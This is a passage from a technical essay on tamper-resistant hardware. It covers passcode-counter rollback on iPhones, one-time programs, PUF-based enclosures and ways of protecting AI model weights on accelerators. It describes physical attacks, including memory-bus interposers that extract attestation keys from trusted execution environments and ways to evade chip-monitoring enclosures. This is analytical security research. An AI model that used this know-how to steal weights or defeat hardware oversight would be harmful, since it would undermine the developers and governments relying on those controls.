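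The phone combines the passcode with a secret number that is built into its main chip and that no software can read. The result is the key that unlocks the user's data. A thief can't copy the flash memory to a fast computer and guess passcodes there, because every guess has to go through that chip. The phone also makes him wait after five wrong guesses, and the wait gets longer with each further mistake. The owner can set the phone to delete everything after ten wrong guesses, which gives a thief a 10 in 10,000 chance of guessing a random four-digit passcode.

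But the phone kept its record of wrong guesses in the flash memory, on a separate chip. Skorobogatov removed that chip, copied it, and rewired it so that he could detach it again. He entered six wrong passcodes, restored the flash from the copy, and could then enter six more. The count never reached ten, so the phone never deleted anything. Each cycle took about 90 seconds, and trying every passcode would take at most 1,667 cycles, or about 40 hours. He was certain to find the passcode if the chip lasted, compared with a 0.1% chance if he had been limited to ten guesses.

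Flash wears out after a few thousand rewrites, so the more than 160,000 cycles needed to try every six-digit passcode would probably have destroyed the chip first. Working duplicates of the chip solve this. His first duplicates failed because the phone also reads some hidden pages that an ordinary copy misses. After finding these, he could prepare duplicates in advance and swap them in, which cut the cycle to 45 seconds. Trying every four-digit passcode then takes about 20 hours, and every six-digit one about three months. At the same rate, a random passcode of eight letters and digits would take around 50 million years, so a user with a long enough passcode hardly needs the counter.

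Encrypting or cryptographically signing the counter doesn't prevent rollback, because the old state is genuine. The device needs memory that an attacker can't restore to an earlier state. Skorobogatov recommended stronger authentication between the chips. Apple moved the counter in later phones, according to the company's *The Secure Enclave*. The Secure Enclave is a small, separate processor inside the main chip. At first it kept its secrets in a plain memory chip that only it could access, and Apple concedes that this chip had no dedicated security features.

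Devices that Apple first released in autumn 2020 or later pair the Enclave with a second-generation secure storage chip that counts passcode guesses itself. Deriving the key to the user's data requires both the right passcode and a value held in this chip. The chip adds one to the counter before it checks each guess, and the same order protects a card's PIN counter from a power cut. If the counter exceeds the limit, which is ten on an iPhone, the chip erases the value.

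A thief can still make perfect copies of the phone's main flash memory, but restoring them no longer changes the counter, and they are unreadable after the erasure. To roll back the counter in this design, he would have to copy the secure storage chip itself, which has its own unique key, tamper detection, and an encrypted link to the Enclave. He would have to do so before the erasing circuit destroyed the chip's secrets, which it is designed to do first.

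An attacker can also try to roll back the Enclave's working memory, part of which sits in ordinary DRAM outside its control. Apple gives each block of data there a number that changes whenever the Enclave writes to the block, and a tree of checks connects these numbers to a small amount of trusted static RAM inside the Enclave. If someone puts back an old block, its number no longer matches, and the Enclave refuses further requests until the device restarts.

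### Why software cannot limit its own use

A program cannot do the counting by itself, without a special chip. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2008) explain why in *One-Time Programs*. They wanted a program that its holder can run only once, on an input of his choice, and that reveals nothing beyond that one result. Such a program would be useful for electronic cash, where a coin must work only once. But the holder can copy software before running it, and even if the program then deletes itself completely, the copy will run on a second input. The same is true of anything a user can copy in full, including an AI model he has downloaded.

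They therefore add hardware, but as little as possible. Their one-time memory holds two secret keys, k0 and k1, and one tamper-proof bit that starts at 0. The user sends a 0 or a 1 to request k0 or k1. If the bit is still 0, the device sets it to 1 and outputs the requested key. Any later request returns an error, so the user can never get the other key.

An older technique called a garbled circuit turns this into a program that runs once. The program's author converts it into a network of logic gates and encrypts every gate. Each bit of the input has two keys, one for 0 and one for 1, and someone who holds one key per input bit can decrypt only enough of the network to compute one result. The author publishes the encrypted network and puts each pair of keys into a one-time memory. The user chooses an input by reading one key from each memory. He can copy the encrypted network, but he can't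 get a second set of keys. In the simplest version, a program that checks a four-digit passcode needs 14 one-time memories, since 14 bits are enough to write any number up to 9,999. Allowing ten guesses would take ten encrypted networks and 140 memories.

Goldwasser and colleagues considered using a complete shielded processor with a run counter, but rejected it as too complex. Such a processor uses its secret key at every step, so an attacker who measures it while it runs may learn the key and then everything else. A one-time memory does no computation and never accesses the key the user didn't choose. Their security argument assumes that memory a device never accesses doesn't leak.

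That assumption looks weaker now than it did in 2008. The device doesn't erase the second key, which stays in its cells. Mitard and colleagues used laser and impedance measurements to read stored bits from chips that had stopped running. They did not test a one-time memory, but a maker of one would have to show that the cells resist such measurements, or wrap them in tamper-responding hardware.

Nobody seems to have built one for general use. According to *One-Time Programs* (2022), a blog post with the same title as the original paper, the hardware the theory requires doesn't exist. Its author and colleagues set out to build one-time programs from the secure hardware already in phones and cloud services. *One Time Programs with Limited Memory* (Durnoga, Dziembowski and colleagues, 2015) does without the special memories, but assumes that the device has limited memory and can leak only a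 limited amount of data. Its result is consistent with the original argument, because an attacker who can extract only part of a program can't make the copy that would defeat it.

### Twenty devices with the same secret

An attacker with a saved copy gets more attempts at one device. He also gets more attempts when many devices hold the same secret, even if no one can roll any of them back.

Suppose that a method of breaking into a module works 5% of the time and triggers the erasure the other 95%. If only one module holds the secret, the attacker gets one attempt, and the owner's secret survives with a probability of 95%. If *n* modules hold it and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the attacker needs only one success. His chance is

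1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

An attacker with a 5% chance of opening each module has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of opening at least one of 20. On average, he wipes 19 modules for every one he opens, but this doesn't matter to him because they all contain the same thing.

| Modules attacked | Chance of learning a secret they all share | Average number of secrets learned if each has its own |
|---|---|---|
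| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 64% | 1 |
| 50 | 92% | 2.5 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 5 |

If each module has its own secret, attacking 20 of them still yields one secret on average. But the attacker can't choose which one, and that secret opens only the module it came from. An attacker who wants one particular bank's key has a 5% chance, however many other modules he buys. Sharing a secret weakens even very good protection. An attacker with a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through all four layers of a membrane would have a 63% chance of learning a secret shared by 10,000 cards, if he could afford to attack them all.

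The attempts are not really independent, and this can change the answer a lot. If the 5% expresses doubt about whether the method works at all, and it either works on every module or on none, 20 attempts are no better than one. If the attacker learns from his failures, he does better than the formula predicts. For example, if his success rate starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point per attempt, his chance over 20 modules is about 96%. Learning from failures seems the more realistic case for a skill such as drilling past a mesh. If each module holds different secrets, an attacker can still practise on other modules, but he has to succeed on the one that matters at the first attempt.

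Apple's phones contain both kinds of secret. Each chip has a unique key, which the phone uses to protect the user's files, and a group key shared by every device with that model of chip. An attacker who extracted the group key from one phone would have it for all of them, while the unique key would help him against only the phone it came from. Apple says that the unique key is created inside the Enclave during manufacture and that neither Apple nor its suppliers can see it, so there should be no list of keys for a thief to steal.

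Some secrets have to exist in more than one place. In the banking system that Clayton and Bond attacked, a branch and the central computer shared a triple DES key because each had to decrypt what the other sent. An attacker can target the least guarded copy, which may be a backup in an ordinary safe that won't erase the key when opened.

Giving each device a different key also protects less than it seems to if all the keys unlock the same data. Suppose a company encrypts one confidential file for 20 modules, each with its own key. An attacker who opens any one of the modules can read the file, so his chance of reading it is again 64%. The separate keys still help the company exclude a stolen module from future files, but they don't protect the file that the module can already open.

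## Keys derived from an intact enclosure

Every module described so far keeps its key in memory while switched off, so some circuit has to stay powered to destroy the key. Another design stores no readable key. When the device starts, it measures tiny manufacturing irregularities in its enclosure and computes a key from the readings. Drilling through the enclosure changes the readings, so the device can no longer compute the key. Engineers call such a measurement a physical unclonable function (PUF) because not even the manufacturer can make a second object with the same irregularities.

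About 20 years ago, an early version covered a single chip with a coating full of randomly placed particles. Researchers at the Fraunhofer institute AISEC and the Technical University of Munich have since extended the idea to enclosures for whole circuit boards.

### From a copper mesh to a key

*Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* describes a cover that Immler, Obermaier and colleagues built in 2019 from flexible printed circuits, a standard industrial product. It contains 16 transmitting and 16 receiving electrodes on separate layers, which cross in 256 regions, each with about 1,800 tiny overlaps. Two conductors this close together can store charge, and the amount they store at a given voltage is their capacitance. Etching leaves the copper slightly uneven, so the capacitance of each region varies from one cover to the next.

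The variation is at most about 0.13 picofarads in a capacitance of 50, so the circuit measures the difference between two capacitances directly. It sends opposite signals through two neighbouring transmitters to one receiver, where the signals would cancel if the capacitances were equal. Eight pairs of transmitters and 16 receivers give 128 readings.

Noise and temperature shift these readings a little, so the device rounds each one to a step on a scale from −10,000 to 10,000. The steps have to be wide enough to absorb the shifts:

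2 × 3.29 × 39 + 2 × 130 ≈ 517.

Here 39 is the typical noise after averaging ten measurements, 3.29 is the multiplier that keeps rounding errors to about 0.1% per reading, and 130 is the largest temperature drift that remained after correction between −20 °C and +60 °C. The team used 40 steps of about 500 each, with half of each step allowing for temperature drift. Without that allowance, each reading would have supplied about 5.2 bits of randomness instead of 4.2, adding about 130 bits across the whole cover.

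A few readings still land in the wrong step, and a key with one wrong bit is useless, so the device needs error correction. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) uses fuzzy commitment. In the factory, the device picks a random secret and encodes it with some redundancy as 128 symbols. It adds each symbol to one of the 128 readings and stores only the sums, called helper data.

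As a simplified example, suppose there are eight steps, numbered 0 to 7, and counting returns to 0 after 7. If the symbol is 6 and the reading is 5, the device stores their sum, which is 3. At the next start it measures 5 again, subtracts it from 3 and gets 6. If noise turns the reading into 4, the result is 7, and the redundancy in the other symbols lets the decoder correct it. Someone who sees only the stored 3 can't tell which symbol went into it. The recovered secret then decrypts the device's other keys, which can be stored in ordinary flash.

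### What a drilled hole destroys

The tracks and the gaps between them are each 100 micrometres wide, so a hole 300 micrometres across must cut at least one electrode in each layer. A cut transmitter spoils 16 readings and a cut receiver spoils 8, with one in common, so the attacker loses 23 of the 128 readings. At a conservative estimate of 3.46 bits per reading, that is 80 bits of the key material. In one test, a single hole through the middle of a transmitter did more damage, moving 47 readings into a different step.

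| Prototype | Area | Hole it is designed to detect | Randomness or secret | Temperature range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-TREPID envelope | 18.5 × 9 cm | 0.3 mm | Up to about 560 bits in the mesh | – |
| Flexible-circuit cover | 14 × 14 cm | 0.3 mm | About 440 bits in the mesh, cautiously estimated | −20 to +60 °C, in tests on three covers |
| Error correction by Garb and colleagues, simulated with the cover's data | – | 0.25 to 0.3 mm | 306-bit secret | +5 to +35 °C |

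The hole size is comparable to commercial practice. The battery-backed envelope around IBM's 4765 card, a successor to the 4758, has at most 300 micrometres between tracks on its most sensitive layer. An HP module with tracks one millimetre wide has also passed Level 4. A 0.3-millimetre drill can cut only about 4.5 millimetres deep, and the circuit board lies 7.4 millimetres below the cover's surface. Immler and colleagues therefore expect a practical attack to need a hole at least half a millimetre wide.

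An attacker can also repair the damage. The team drilled a 0.3-millimetre hole, reconnected the two severed electrodes, and found only 8 readings in the wrong step. That leaves about 28 bits to guess, roughly 270 million possibilities, which one ordinary computer could try in a second. In a second test they drilled a 5-millimetre hole, wide enough to hold a probe over the chip underneath, and rejoined four electrodes with thin copper wire. This left 18 wrong readings, or 62 bits to guess. The attacker in Skorobogatov's estimate, who has 10,000 computers, could search that many possibilities in about five days.

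These figures only partly count against the design. The researchers had made the second repair easier by reconnecting two of the electrodes from inside before mounting the cover. In both tests, a separate measurement of absolute capacitance, rather than differences, still clearly showed the damage, so an intact device would have refused to start. The guessing also assumes that the attacker has somehow obtained all the undamaged readings.

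### What the undamaged part gives away

One way to get the readings is to let the device take them. A thief drills through the cover while the power is off, places a needle on the wire that carries the digitised readings to the key-generating chip, and switches the device on. The device measures its damaged cover, and the thief copies the readings before any check can react. Faster erasure would not help, because the thief never needed a stored key. The secret is protected because the drilling destroyed information needed to derive the key.

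Error correction weakens this protection, because a decoder that corrects noise also corrects some of the errors caused by damage. Immler and colleagues point out that an attacker would work at the temperature at which the factory first measured the cover, so that none of the decoder's capacity is used up by temperature drift and all of it can correct the errors caused by his hole. Building the key from only the most stable readings could reduce the need for error correction, but it leaves blind spots in the mesh where a hole would not change the key.

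Garb and colleagues based their solution on the wiretap channel, a model that Aaron Wyner published in 1975. In this model, a sender transmits to a receiver over a good line while an eavesdropper listens over a worse one. A suitable code puts the message in positions that only the receiver can read and fills the positions that both can read with random symbols. In the enclosure, the good line is the intact mesh with ordinary noise, and the worse one is the mesh after drilling.

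In the simulation, which used eight steps, 102 of the 128 coded positions were reliable for the legitimate device. An attacker with a drilled cover could also read 22 of those 102, so those 22 hold random symbols. The attacker was left with about 100 bits of uncertainty about the rest. The 306 bits in the table count all 102 positions, including the 22 the attacker can read.

The same simulation quantifies the trade-off between tolerating noise and detecting damage. Accepting a 5% chance of error in each position would have left the attacker with 163 bits of uncertainty. Lowering that chance to one in a million cut the uncertainty to 100 bits, below the 120 that Germany's information security agency recommends.

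A later analysis, Maringer and Hiller's *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025), suggests that even 100 may be too generous. It assumes that the attacker learns every undamaged reading. The secret's length per reading is then at most the information in a reading multiplied by the share of readings that the attack destroys. With three bits per reading and 18% destroyed, the limit is 0.54 bits per reading, or about 69 bits for a cover with 128 readings. This limit is for very long codes, and short ones do worse. Maringer and Hiller calculate that a mesh needs at least 459 three-bit readings for 128-bit security, and that 1,400 are enough.

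The two papers differ mainly on what a hole does to the rest of the mesh. Garb and colleagues simulate an attack that also disturbs readings away from the cut electrodes, and the test in which 47 readings moved supports them. But the repaired hole, with only 8 wrong readings, shows a patient attacker can undo much of that disturbance, so it seems safer for a designer to assume less of it. The papers also differ on the helper data. Besides the sums, the device stores how far each reading lay from the middle of its step, which can reveal something about the reading. Garb and colleagues accept this because the data sits behind the enclosure, whereas Maringer and Hiller assume the attacker has it and choose the offsets so that they reveal nothing.

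Their figures also cover a stronger attacker, who taps the mesh directly with perfect instruments and averages away all the noise. They assume, but did not measure, that the several holes he needs destroy 36% of the readings. They recommend hardware that prevents an attacker from taking such measurements.

Adding readings is difficult. A mesh with 32 electrodes in each layer would give 512 readings, but a hole that cuts one electrode per layer would spoil only 47 of them, or 9% instead of 18%, so the secret needs more than 459 readings. Dividing the same area into four times as many cells also halves the natural variation between them, according to the statistical model that Immler and colleagues use, while the circuit noise stays the same.

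### The race returns when the device starts

While the device is off, its memory holds no key, so the device has nothing to erase and a thief gains nothing by chilling the memory. No alarm circuit is running, so he cannot disable one by cutting its power. Immler and colleagues also X-rayed a cover in two and three dimensions. They could see the tracks but found nothing that would reveal the capacitances.

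Once the device has started, the recovered key and the data it unlocks sit in ordinary volatile memory, as in any other module. Every term of the time budget applies again. The cover therefore keeps checking itself for as long as the power is on:

- It tests the electrodes for breaks and short circuits.
- It compares each reading with its value at start-up and with the previous one.
- It looks for any absolute capacitance that strays more than 15% from the average.

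A failed check triggers zeroization. The sensing unit also sends the protected computer a "heartbeat", a signal whose frequency varies at random. If an attacker destroys the unit in one quick strike, the heartbeat stops, which raises the alarm.

One pass over all 128 differences takes about 38 milliseconds, or 384 if each is measured ten times. Even the faster pass takes almost ten times as long as the 4 milliseconds Utimaco allows for erasure, though the test for broken tracks is much quicker. A drill advancing at one centimetre per second would need about 740 milliseconds to reach the board, so the cover could complete several passes first.

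Deriving the key from the enclosure does not make erasure easier. Immler and colleagues leave the rest of the device to deal with data remanence and to hold enough internal reserve power to finish zeroization if someone cuts the supply. Chilling the memory or stopping the clock therefore threatens a running PUF module as much as any other, and an attacker who got past the cover could read its registers with static side-channel attacks.

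The design does force the attacker to break in while the sensors have mains power. The prototype's measuring circuit draws 175 milliamps, more than 7,000 times the current that the battery considered earlier could sustain for five years. This high current supports the objection to batteries in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures*.

### Shipping, ageing and manufacture

The main practical advantage of these enclosures is in shipping. Makers typically send battery-backed modules by priority shipping, in insulated boxes with gel packs, to avoid false alarms in transit. A PUF module travels switched off, so it can't trigger a false alarm. *FORTRESS*, the most complete of the Munich designs, combines the envelope, a small sensor chip and a key management system into a PUF-based HSM, and includes a shipping procedure.

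The drawback is that a PUF module does not react to tampering while it is switched off, whereas a battery-backed module reacts at the first cut. A thief can drill into the PUF module, repair the damage and measure the result. He can spend his ten years on the real device instead of practising on copies, although a failed attempt may still destroy the key permanently.

Ageing is a problem because the mesh has to give nearly the same readings for the life of the product. Immler and colleagues repeatedly dried covers at 110 °C and then exposed them to 90 °C at 85% humidity. Most readings returned to within 30 units of their original values, well inside a step of 500. The exceptions were in the folded flaps, which potting would have held in place in a finished product. *FORTRESS* also supports measuring the cover again and storing new helper data. A designer would have to allow this only after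 the device had recovered the old key, since otherwise a drilled cover could become the new reference.

A false rejection occurs when an intact device fails to recover its secret. In simulations by Garb and colleagues at 20 °C, this happened between one and four times in a million starts. Each failure triggers zeroization in their scheme. A company with 10,000 devices that each restart once a day would see a failure every 25 to 100 days. Letting the device try again would save most intact devices that fail, but it would also give a thief with a needle on the wire a second set of readings to average with the first.

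The advocates' case is least settled on manufacturing. Immler and colleagues chose flexible circuits because many factories can make them, whereas a buyer of the specialised battery-backed envelopes depends on a single supplier. Some factories can make tracks 25 micrometres wide, which would detect much smaller holes. But finer tracks have more breaks and short circuits, and every cover must be free of these when the factory takes its first readings. The repair tests also led the team to recommend special materials that are harder to mend, such as a base layer with randomly scattered particles. Using them would lose part of the advantage of a standard product.

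*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a report on hardware that could enforce rules on the use of AI chips, includes a PUF enclosure among the ways to protect the chips from tampering. It lists four devices on sale with a Level 4 rating, from IBM and Private Machines, and finds little public information about how either company protects them.

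## Erasing model weights held in protected hardware

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine what the model can do. A developer who keeps them secret is in much the same position as the bank with its PIN keys. According to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a thief who copies the weights gets the result of that spending. With a little further training, the thief can also remove the model's safeguards. But developers often run their models in cloud companies' data centres or on a customer's premises, where other people can open the machines.

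The obvious way to protect the weights is to copy the design of IBM's card. The developer encrypts the weights, stores them on an ordinary drive, and keeps only the key in memory that a tamper sensor can erase. This works well against someone who steals the drive or a switched-off server. It protects a server less while it is running the model, because in practice a large model can't run on encrypted weights.

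### Where the weights are readable

AI models run on accelerators, chips that do a huge amount of arithmetic in parallel. NVIDIA's H100, a well-known example, has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of dynamic RAM that sit beside the processor in the same package. The processor repeatedly reads weights from these stacks while it generates an answer. Even when the chip's protective features are switched on, the H100 decrypts its inputs into its own memory, and after that "everything runs in plaintext inside the GPU", according to Edgeless Systems, which sells security software for such machines.

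Destroying the storage key therefore makes the copy on the drive useless, but the copy in working memory is still readable, and the accelerator could keep running the model without the key. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for AI labs, and want tamper protection to cover the computing cores and the accelerator's memory as well as the small component that holds the keys.

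A designer can also keep less of the model decrypted at any one time. *Tessera* (2026) describes a method for accelerators in devices such as cars and medical equipment, where the owner or a thief can easily reach the hardware. The method keeps the weights encrypted in main memory and decrypts each piece straight into static RAM on the chip just before use. The paper also reports an attack on one of NVIDIA's small Jetson computers that recovered all the weights of three small models from shared memory, with only administrator-level access and without exploiting a software flaw. On-chip static RAM also loses its data within milliseconds of a power cut, unless an attacker keeps it powered, as in Volt Boot. A data-centre accelerator would have to decrypt data much faster, since an H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its memory.

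### How long each erasure takes

That bandwidth sets a lower limit on the time an H100 needs to overwrite its memory:

80 GB ÷ 3,000 GB/s ≈ 0.027 seconds.

The B200, a later GPU, has more than twice the memory and more than twice the bandwidth, so overwriting its memory takes about the same time. The size of the AI model makes no difference either. A terabyte of weights needs at least 13 H100s, but they can all overwrite their memory at once.

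| What the device destroys | Amount | Rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the stored weights | 32 bytes | – | At most 4 milliseconds, by Utimaco's limit for its own module |
| The working memory of one H100 | 80 GB | 3 TB/s | 27 milliseconds or more |
| The stored weights themselves, on a fast solid-state drive | 1 TB | 5 GB/s (assumed) | 200 seconds |

Overwriting the drive is too slow for an emergency. It also might not work, because a solid-state drive usually writes new data to fresh cells and leaves the old data in place until later. If the weights on the drive are encrypted, only the key and the working memory need to be erased.

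Suppose that a mesh like the capacitive cover from Munich surrounds the accelerator and takes 38 milliseconds to check all its electrodes. Then t_detect is 38 milliseconds and t_act is 27. Overwritten memory has nothing left to fade, so t_fade is zero and the left side of the time budget is about 65 milliseconds. A drill moving at one centimetre per second advances only 0.65 millimetres in that time. In the Munich design, the circuit board lies 7.4 millimetres below the cover's surface, and the thief would still have to attach a probe after reaching it. As long as the power stays on, the weights would be erased long before the thief could read them.

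An attacker who controls the server's software can be much faster. An H100 can send 80 gigabytes to other chips in roughly a fifth of a second, or to the rest of the server in a little over a second. Both are slower than the overwrite, but the attacker doesn't disturb the mesh, so nothing triggers the overwrite.

Losing power also makes the defender's job harder. An overwrite needs electricity, a clock and a working memory controller, and IBM's engineers designed their card's response not to depend on such things. If the overwrite drew the full 1,200 watts that a B200 can give off as heat, it would use about 32 joules in 27 milliseconds. A capacitor charged to 48 volts would need at least 28,000 microfarads to supply that, 2,800 times the capacitance of one that could keep an alarm circuit like the 4758's running. The real requirement is probably lower, because the arithmetic units can stay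 idle. A small battery stores enough energy but can't deliver it that fast.

Without the overwrite, erasure takes t_fade, the time the memory needs to lose its contents after the power is cut. The ordinary memory modules that 3mdeb tested mostly lost their contents within a few seconds, though one took two minutes. Even three seconds is about 110 times as long as the overwrite. Cutting the power is a quick and reliable way to erase a small key in static RAM, but it is slower than overwriting for 80 gigabytes of dynamic RAM, so a good design would overwrite first and then cut the power.

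HBM has two advantages over those modules. Its stacks sit in the same package as the processor, so a thief can't unplug them and move them to another machine, and accelerators run hot, which makes memory lose data faster. But 3mdeb and Halderman's team tested ordinary modules, so their figures are only a rough guide to how long HBM keeps its data.

### Encryption without an alarm

Cloud companies already sell confidential computing, which protects data while it is in use. A processor sets aside an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), that the machine's operating system and administrators can't read, and encrypts whatever that area writes to main memory. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The processor also provides an attestation, a signed statement about the hardware and the running code that anyone can trace back to the manufacturer. A developer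 can set up a server that releases the key that decrypts the weights only to machines with a valid attestation.

NVIDIA extended this to the H100. Its engineers recall in ACM Queue that they asked for the necessary features late in the chip's development. The chip reserves a protected region of HBM that outsiders can't access and where it works at full speed. On its *Confidential AI Solutions* page, NVIDIA promises protection "even from the host infrastructure provider" and describes a customer that keeps the weights of its voice models encrypted while the models run. By Edgeless Systems' account, that can only be true outside the accelerator, because the weights are unencrypted inside it and the chip relies on access rules to keep people out.

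A TEE is a form of tamper resistance. It has no mesh, temperature limit or battery-powered alarm, so opening the server's case triggers nothing, and t_detect therefore has no upper limit in the time budget. The protection lasts only as long as the encryption and access rules hold, and researchers defeated them cheaply in three attacks in 2025.

All three use an interposer, a small circuit that sits between the processor and a memory module, so the attacker needs physical access to the server.

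| Attack | Memory | Reported cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Reads encrypted traffic and extracts the key that signs Intel SGX attestations |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Misdirects memory accesses and gains read and write access to memory that SGX protects |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Extracts attestation keys from Intel servers and signing keys from a protected AMD virtual machine |

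The cost figure for WireTap comes from SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. The figure for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the attack with the University of Birmingham. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) found in *TEE.fail* that earlier estimates of about $170,000 for such equipment were far too high. They built theirs from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

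TEE.fail recovers secret keys from encrypted memory without breaking the cipher. Server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted block. An observer can't read a block but can recognise it when it reappears. Signing software often looks up values in a table, and the pieces of the secret key determine which entries it fetches. An observer who can tell the entries apart by their encrypted form can therefore learn the key piece by piece. Chuang and colleagues extracted an Intel attestation key from a single signing operation, on a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date.

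Older SGX processors for personal computers used stronger encryption. Chuang and colleagues explain that moving to a weaker form let the protected memory grow from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte, and that Intel has told them it can't fix the encryption on existing processors with an update. AI models also favor the weaker form because they need both a very large protected memory and very high speed.

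A stolen attestation key lets an attacker forge a valid attestation for a machine that has no protection. The team also passed NVIDIA's check by presenting an attestation from an accelerator in a different computer. They then ran a language model chat program that appeared to be protected but was outside any TEE. They didn't demonstrate the theft of a commercial model's weights. But if a developer's server releases the weights' key to any machine with a valid attestation, it would presumably release it to theirs, so a thief wouldn't need access to the HBM.

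The manufacturers don't regard this as a flaw they need to fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the work doesn't change Intel's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations, for the same reason. This position is defensible for a server in a guarded building, but the customer has to trust whoever guards it. That is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's promise of protection from the host provider, whose staff can reach the memory sockets. Thiergart and colleagues add that the threat models for commercial accelerators also exclude physical attacks, and that on NVIDIA's more recent Blackwell chips, the isolation of the accelerator's memory depends on a TEE in the server's main processor.

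Since the researchers disclosed their attack, some services have started to check where a server is, or to accept only processors they know to be in a secure place. Just as tamper evidence depends on an honest inspector, these checks depend on the building's owner being honest and careful. Confidential computing was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

### Putting an alarm round the accelerator

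An enclosure with its own sensors would detect an attacker opening the machine to reach a memory socket. Two proposals from 2025 describe such enclosures for AI chips, though neither is mainly about theft. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes attaching a small monitoring processor to each accelerator so that governments and companies can prove what they use their accelerators for. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses similar mechanisms, including chips that stop working without a valid licence. In both cases the chip's owner may be the attacker, as with the electronic cash wallet.

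The sensing options include the mesh and Anti-Tamper Radio. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* adds sensors for radiation, lasers, voltage glitches, temperature, and how fast the temperature changes. A limit on the rate of change could help with the Arctic drone, which needs a wide temperature range but shouldn't normally cool by 50 degrees in a minute. The proposal also recommends spreading many sensors around the enclosure, each able to trigger the response alone, so that an attacker can't disable the whole system at a single point. O'Gara and colleagues also want the defences to check one another, so that attackers can't study and defeat them one at a time.

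A battery keeps the sensors running when the machine is off. O'Gara and colleagues suggest powering the devices even during shipment, or using an enclosure that supplies the key itself, like the PUF covers from Munich. An accelerator holds no weights in transit, but the alarm still has to protect the device's identity key and circuitry. Otherwise someone could alter the device on the way and then receive the weights.

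The right response depends on what the attacker wants. If he is after the weights, the enclosure has to delete the data and the keys, and the owner has to find out. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that each accelerator regularly send an "all OK" signal, so that silence prompts an inspection. If the attacker wants to use the chip without the monitoring, deleting data achieves little, because he can load his own. The enclosure then has to disable the chip permanently. The two proposals list several ways to do it:

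- Capacitors can send a destructive voltage through the chip. A manufacturer could add these to existing designs.
- Antifuses, tiny connections that close permanently under high voltage, can make the circuitry unusable. The manufacturer has to build these into the chip.
- A thin layer of nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, can destroy the chip's surface after a small electrical pulse.
- The enclosure can delete the key the chip needs to start up, or the calibration data without which its connections don't work.

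The last option is the least destructive, but it depends on a secret that many devices may share. If every accelerator of one type runs the same start-up software, a thief who obtains one readable copy, perhaps from an employee of the manufacturer, can revive all the chips he has disabled.

Destroying the processor doesn't erase the weights. The HBM stacks are separate chips, and they may hold their charge for a while after the processor burns out. By then nothing is left to overwrite them. An enclosure that has to both protect the weights and disable the chip should therefore overwrite the memory before destroying the processor, which delays the destruction by at least 27 milliseconds.

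### Heat, repairs and false alarms

IBM's sealed card already had trouble getting rid of heat, and a B200 produces up to 1,200 watts. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) names cooling and the high-speed links between chips as obstacles to enclosing accelerators, since both have to cross the enclosure's wall. A sensing layer between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat well. If the layer surrounds both, air or liquid has to pass through it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests forcing air through metal foam, which leaves no straight path for a probe. A radio sensor could monitor the foam. With liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside, so no open pipe leads in.

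The links are easier to protect in principle, because the accelerators can encrypt what they send one another. Thiergart and colleagues require this encryption, although it means encrypting up to 900 gigabytes a second on an H100.

Accelerators break down, and nobody can open the enclosure to replace one without losing the security it provides. If each accelerator had a 5% chance of failing in a year, the chance of at least one failure would be 34% in an enclosure with eight and 98% in one with 72, the number in NVIDIA's NVL72 rack. The builder of a large enclosure would have to include spares and leave the broken accelerators in place.

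A thief who opens a larger enclosure also gets more of the model. A terabyte of weights fills the memory of at least 13 H100s, so if each H100 has its own enclosure, he gets at most 8% of the model from the first one he opens. With a 5% chance of success per attempt, he would need about 260 attempts on average to collect all 13 parts, assuming that the data centre runs enough copies of the model to give him that many tries. If a single enclosure holds all 13 H100s, he would need about 20 attempts. Separate enclosures help only if each accelerator's key can decrypt nothing except its own part of the file.

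False alarms matter more for accelerators than for bank modules because there are so many accelerators. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a false alarm rate that is small for one chip can still disrupt a cluster of thousands, and the largest training runs use more than 100,000. If each chip averaged one false alarm per century, a cluster of 100,000 would have 1,000 a year, or almost three a day.

The harm a false alarm does depends on how the enclosure responds. If it only erases its memory, the developer still has the weights and can send them again. Filling an H100's memory over a fast network connection takes about a second. A bank that loses its only copy of a key is much worse off, so an enclosure for weights could use more sensitive sensors than an HSM. The inspection is the expensive part, because the developer, like IBM, has to make sure nobody has altered the erased device.

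If the enclosure destroys the chip, the same alarm rate ruins 1% of the cluster every year, or 3% over a working life of about three years. The flexible-guarantees proposal gives 1% to 2% as a guess at the extra cost that would be acceptable in typical cases, so false alarms alone could exceed it.

### A module built for weights

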